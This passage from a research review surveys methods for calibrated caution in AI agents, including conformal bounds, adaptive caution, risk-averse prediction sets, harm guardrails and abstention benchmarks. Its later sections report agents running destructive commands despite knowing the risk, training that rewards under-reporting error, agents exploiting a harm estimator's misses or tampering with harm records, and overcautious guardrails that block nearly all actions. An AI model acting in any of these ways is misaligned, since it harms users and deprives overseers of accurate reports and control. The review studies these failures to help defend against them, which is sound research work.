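The bounds were tight enough to be useful. A drone that stops safely after every warning crashes only when the network misses a failure, so its crash rate with hidden obstacles would be at most 15.4% instead of 51.4%. On the real drone, the network predicted all 11 failures in time. It gave false alarms on one of 13 safe flights with scattered obstacles and two of six with hidden ones.

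For the middle policy, 4 of 30 predictions were wrong. This 13.3% error rate is slightly above the bound, but the difference could easily be chance. Farid and colleagues also suggest that differences between simulated and real camera images could be responsible. Their bounds assume that new environments come from the training distribution, and they leave failure prediction under distribution shift to future work.

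### Adjusting caution after each decision

An agent can also learn how cautious to be from the results of its decisions, without estimating its error. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adapt the update rule of adaptive conformal inference for this purpose:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t).

Here λ_t is how boldly the agent acts, ε is the average loss its user will accept, ℓ_t is the loss (between 0 and 1) from the latest decision, and η is the step size. A high-loss decision makes the agent more cautious, and a run of low-loss decisions makes it bolder.

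The method needs a safe setting, λ_safe. If the agent stays at or below this setting for K decisions in a row, its average loss over those decisions must be no more than ε. The average loss after t decisions, for t of at least K, is then at most

ε + ( (λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K ) / t.

For example, if the agent starts 0.5 above the safe setting, with a step size of 0.05 and K = 5, the second term is 15/t, so after 300 decisions the agent's average loss is at most 5 percentage points above the limit.

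As with adaptive conformal inference, this holds for any sequence of events. But the agent has to observe the loss from each decision, and someone has to know a safe setting. For a warehouse robot, that could be standing still, but a car on a motorway can't always stop safely.

Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a busy area, using a video of real pedestrians. The aim was to keep an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person.

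| Planner | Time to reach the goal | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 seconds | Yes |
| Avoids adaptive conformal prediction sets | 24.7 to 27.2 seconds | Yes, at every step size |
| New controller, smallest step size | 20.0 seconds | Yes |
| New controller, three larger step sizes | 16.2 to 17.4 seconds | No |
| Always very cautious | Never reached it | No |

The controller reacted only to people who affected its route, so it was faster than the planner based on prediction sets. When that planner mispredicted a distant pedestrian's path, its prediction sets grew and could block the robot completely.

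With the smallest step size, the controller collided with someone even though its average distance from the nearest person was 3.3 metres, well above the target. A limit on average loss does not rule out rare, severe failures. The experiment also used only one scene, a recording in which people could not react to the robot.

The team also simulated a factory robot that picks items off a conveyor belt. The controller adjusted the belt's speed and kept the average rate of failed grasps over 1,000 runs at or below the 5% limit. In simulated stock trading, it kept losses at the chosen limit even when the price forecasts were slightly worse than forecasts with no predictive value.

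### Changing policy only when a lower bound improves

Thomas and colleagues proposed *high-confidence policy improvement* in 2015. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. With this method, the agent adopts a new policy only if a high-confidence lower bound on the new policy's performance is above the current policy's performance.

For the spoken-command robot, suppose the current policy earns 0.40 per command and a candidate earns 0.55 on average in trials. Outcomes range from −9 to 1, so Hoeffding's margin is ten times as wide as it is for an error rate. After 2,000 trials, the 95% lower bound on the candidate's average is 0.28, so the robot keeps its current policy. After 10,000 trials, the bound is 0.43, so the robot switches to the candidate.

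Testing an unproven policy 10,000 times could be dangerous. The developer can instead use records from the current policy and weight each one by how much more likely the new policy is to take the same actions. This is importance weighting applied to actions, and the weights for each step are multiplied together. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each of ten actions in a task, that record has a weight of 1,024, which makes the margin of error very wide.

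*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the rule to a driving agent and calculates the lower bound by resampling test data. Bounds from resampling are usually tighter than Hoeffding's but hold only approximately. The rule also compares the policies only on the developer's data, so a new driving policy that is better on the recorded roads could be worse in another city.

### Prediction sets for risk-averse decisions

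In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) studied how a risk-averse agent should use a prediction set. They proved that if the agent knows only how often its sets contain the truth, it should choose the action with the best worst-case result over the outcomes in the set. The agent is then guaranteed at least that result with the same probability that the set contains the truth.

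They tested this with chest X-rays, using these values for each action:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the set contains "normal" and "pneumonia", the worst-case value is 0 for no action, 2 for antibiotics, 2 for quarantine and 4 for more tests, so the agent orders more tests. If a calibrated model gives an 80% chance of "normal" and a 20% chance of "pneumonia", an agent that maximises the average value takes no action, which averages 8 compared with 4.6 for more tests but leaves one in five such patients with untreated pneumonia.

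Kiyani and colleagues also developed Risk-Averse Calibration, a way to build sets that suit the decision. The rule that maximises average value took no action on more than 60% of the COVID-19 cases. Their method reduced this to less than 10%, with less than a 5% drop in average value. In a test on film recommendations, it reduced recommendations of films that users disliked by 75%, with a 15% drop in average value. The method therefore suits people who care most about avoiding serious mistakes.

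The researchers divided the X-rays at random into training, calibration and test data, so there was no distribution shift. The guarantee requires the calibration and test data to be exchangeable. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) does test a cautious decision rule under shift, on two regression datasets. The rule did better under shift than acting as if the forecasts were correct, and only slightly worse when there was no shift. However, the shifts preserved the calibration property that the rule relies on, and users cannot assume that shifts in practice will do the same.

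The guarantee is also an average over all patients, so the selection effect applies. If the guarantee may fail for 5% of patients and the agent leaves 10% untreated, it could fail for half of the untreated patients. Kiyani and colleagues left guarantees for each action to future work, and *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) takes up this problem.

### Blocking actions that might cause harm

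*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a guardrail that blocks an action if a bound on its probability of harm is too high. The guardrail assigns a probability to each of many theories of how the world works and updates these probabilities as data arrive. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any sufficiently plausible theory predicts.

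A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the more likely theories. For example, suppose three theories have these probabilities:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% |
| B | 25% | 4% |
| C | 5% | 60% |

The average chance of harm is 4.7%. If α is 0.10, only A and B are plausible, and the bound is 4%. If α is 0.04, C is plausible too, and the bound is 60%. A guardrail that blocks actions with a bound above 5% would allow the action when α is 0.10 and block it when α is 0.04.

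The bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is less than δ times the probability the system initially gave to the true theory. It remains valid when the agent's own actions change the data. But the true theory has to be on the list, so the bound would not protect the agent in the drug example from an earlier section if its list included no theory in which high doses are harmful.

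Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent that repeatedly chose between ten actions with unknown rewards. If a reward was above a certain limit, the agent "died" and the episode ended. They ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few deaths but also little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions, and deaths were frequent. In between, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that uses the average chance of harm.

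The agent started with 1,024 equally likely theories. Guaranteeing the bound with 95% probability would require α below about 0.00005, well within the range where the guardrail is extremely cautious. At larger values of α, the bound was usually above the true chance of harm, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a 50% chance of harm, it was usually too low, so a high rate of valid bounds over all actions hid failures on the more dangerous ones.

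Even computing each risk exactly may not be enough to keep an agent safe. A guardrail that used the true theory and allowed risks of up to 10% per step still failed to prevent many deaths. An agent that faces a 10% chance of death at every step has a 93% chance of dying within 25 steps. The limit on each action therefore has to be much stricter if the agent takes many actions.

### Language-model agents that should stop

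Applying the 6% rule to a language model's own forecasts could lead to large losses. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts of its chance of success before each software repair averaged 99%, but it completed only 22% of the repairs. With the robot's payoffs, attempting every repair would yield an average of −6.8 per repair, compared with 0.4 for asking a person.

Forecasts made during a task could let an operator stop an agent that is going wrong. But *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that a forecaster may only detect which tasks are hard. Suppose an agent fails 90% of its attempts at hard tasks and 10% of its attempts at easy ones, and attempts equal numbers of each. A forecaster that uses only task difficulty has an AUROC of 0.90 over all attempts, but 0.5 on repeated attempts at any one task, which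 is no better than chance. An operator could use it to decide whether to start a task, but not when to stop the agent. The study therefore compares repeated attempts at the same task by the same agent.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents stop when they should, without asking them for a numerical forecast. It has 263 pairs of tasks, and in each pair the agent should act in one version and abstain in the other, for example because information is missing. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always abstains scores zero. Across 17 models, scores ranged from 33.0% for GPT-4o to 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models were right 21 percentage points more often when they should act than when they should abstain. The median agent failed to abstain in 41% of the pairs whose task it could complete.

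Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found that models often recognise, when asked, that a command to delete all files is dangerous, but may still run such commands when working as agents. The gap persisted in more capable models and in reasoning models. Developers should therefore not rely on an agent to act on its own forecast. A separate program can compare the forecast with a threshold and block the action if the forecast doesn't meet it, much as KnowNo does for robots.

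### Objections

Bounds can make an agent too cautious to be useful. The very cautious robot never crossed the busy area, and Bengio and colleagues' strictest guardrail blocked almost everything. They list limiting this overcaution as an open problem and suggest a mentor could show the agent which actions are harmless. Tighter bounds and easy ways of gathering information also help.

Asking for help also takes human attention. If a group of robots takes 1,000 steps a day and asks for help on 58% of them, as KnowNo did in the sorting task, a person who spends one minute on each question needs nearly ten hours. Tired people make mistakes. If one answer in 20 is wrong and leads to a failure, asking is worth −0.1 instead of 0.4, which is worse than stopping. Ren and colleagues suggest including human error in future versions of their method.

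A third danger is that training rewards an agent for reporting a low error. Suppose trainers penalise an agent by the squared difference between its reported chance of error, r, and the result, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The agent minimises its expected penalty by reporting its true chance of error. Now suppose they add a penalty of 0.14r, perhaps because users prefer agents that ask fewer questions. The agent then minimises its expected penalty by reporting 7 percentage points too low. If its true chance of error is 12%, it reports 5% and acts instead of asking.

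Training the estimator separately removes this incentive, but the agent can still learn to exploit the estimator's mistakes. If an estimator independently misses 1% of harmful actions, an agent that proposes 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. Bengio and colleagues ask how to stop agents from finding such loopholes, but have no answer. They also warn that an agent could interfere with how harm is recorded. If this went undetected, every later estimate would look better than it should.

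### The environment proposed in 2016

Nobody appears to have built the speech environment that Amodei and colleagues proposed, in which a learning agent would respond to estimates of its own transcription error. Researchers have studied parts of it separately. KnowNo's robots interpret ambiguous instructions and ask for help, but the instructions are text, and the robots do not learn when to ask by trial and error. Bengio and colleagues' agent learns from its rewards under a bound on harm, but it has no speech or images to interpret.

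Building the environment looks feasible with current tools. A simulated robot could receive recorded commands with known transcripts, at noise levels and in accents absent from its training data. It could act, ask a question, move closer, try something reversible or stop. Researchers could then compare its error estimates with its actual errors, across all commands and across only those it acted on.
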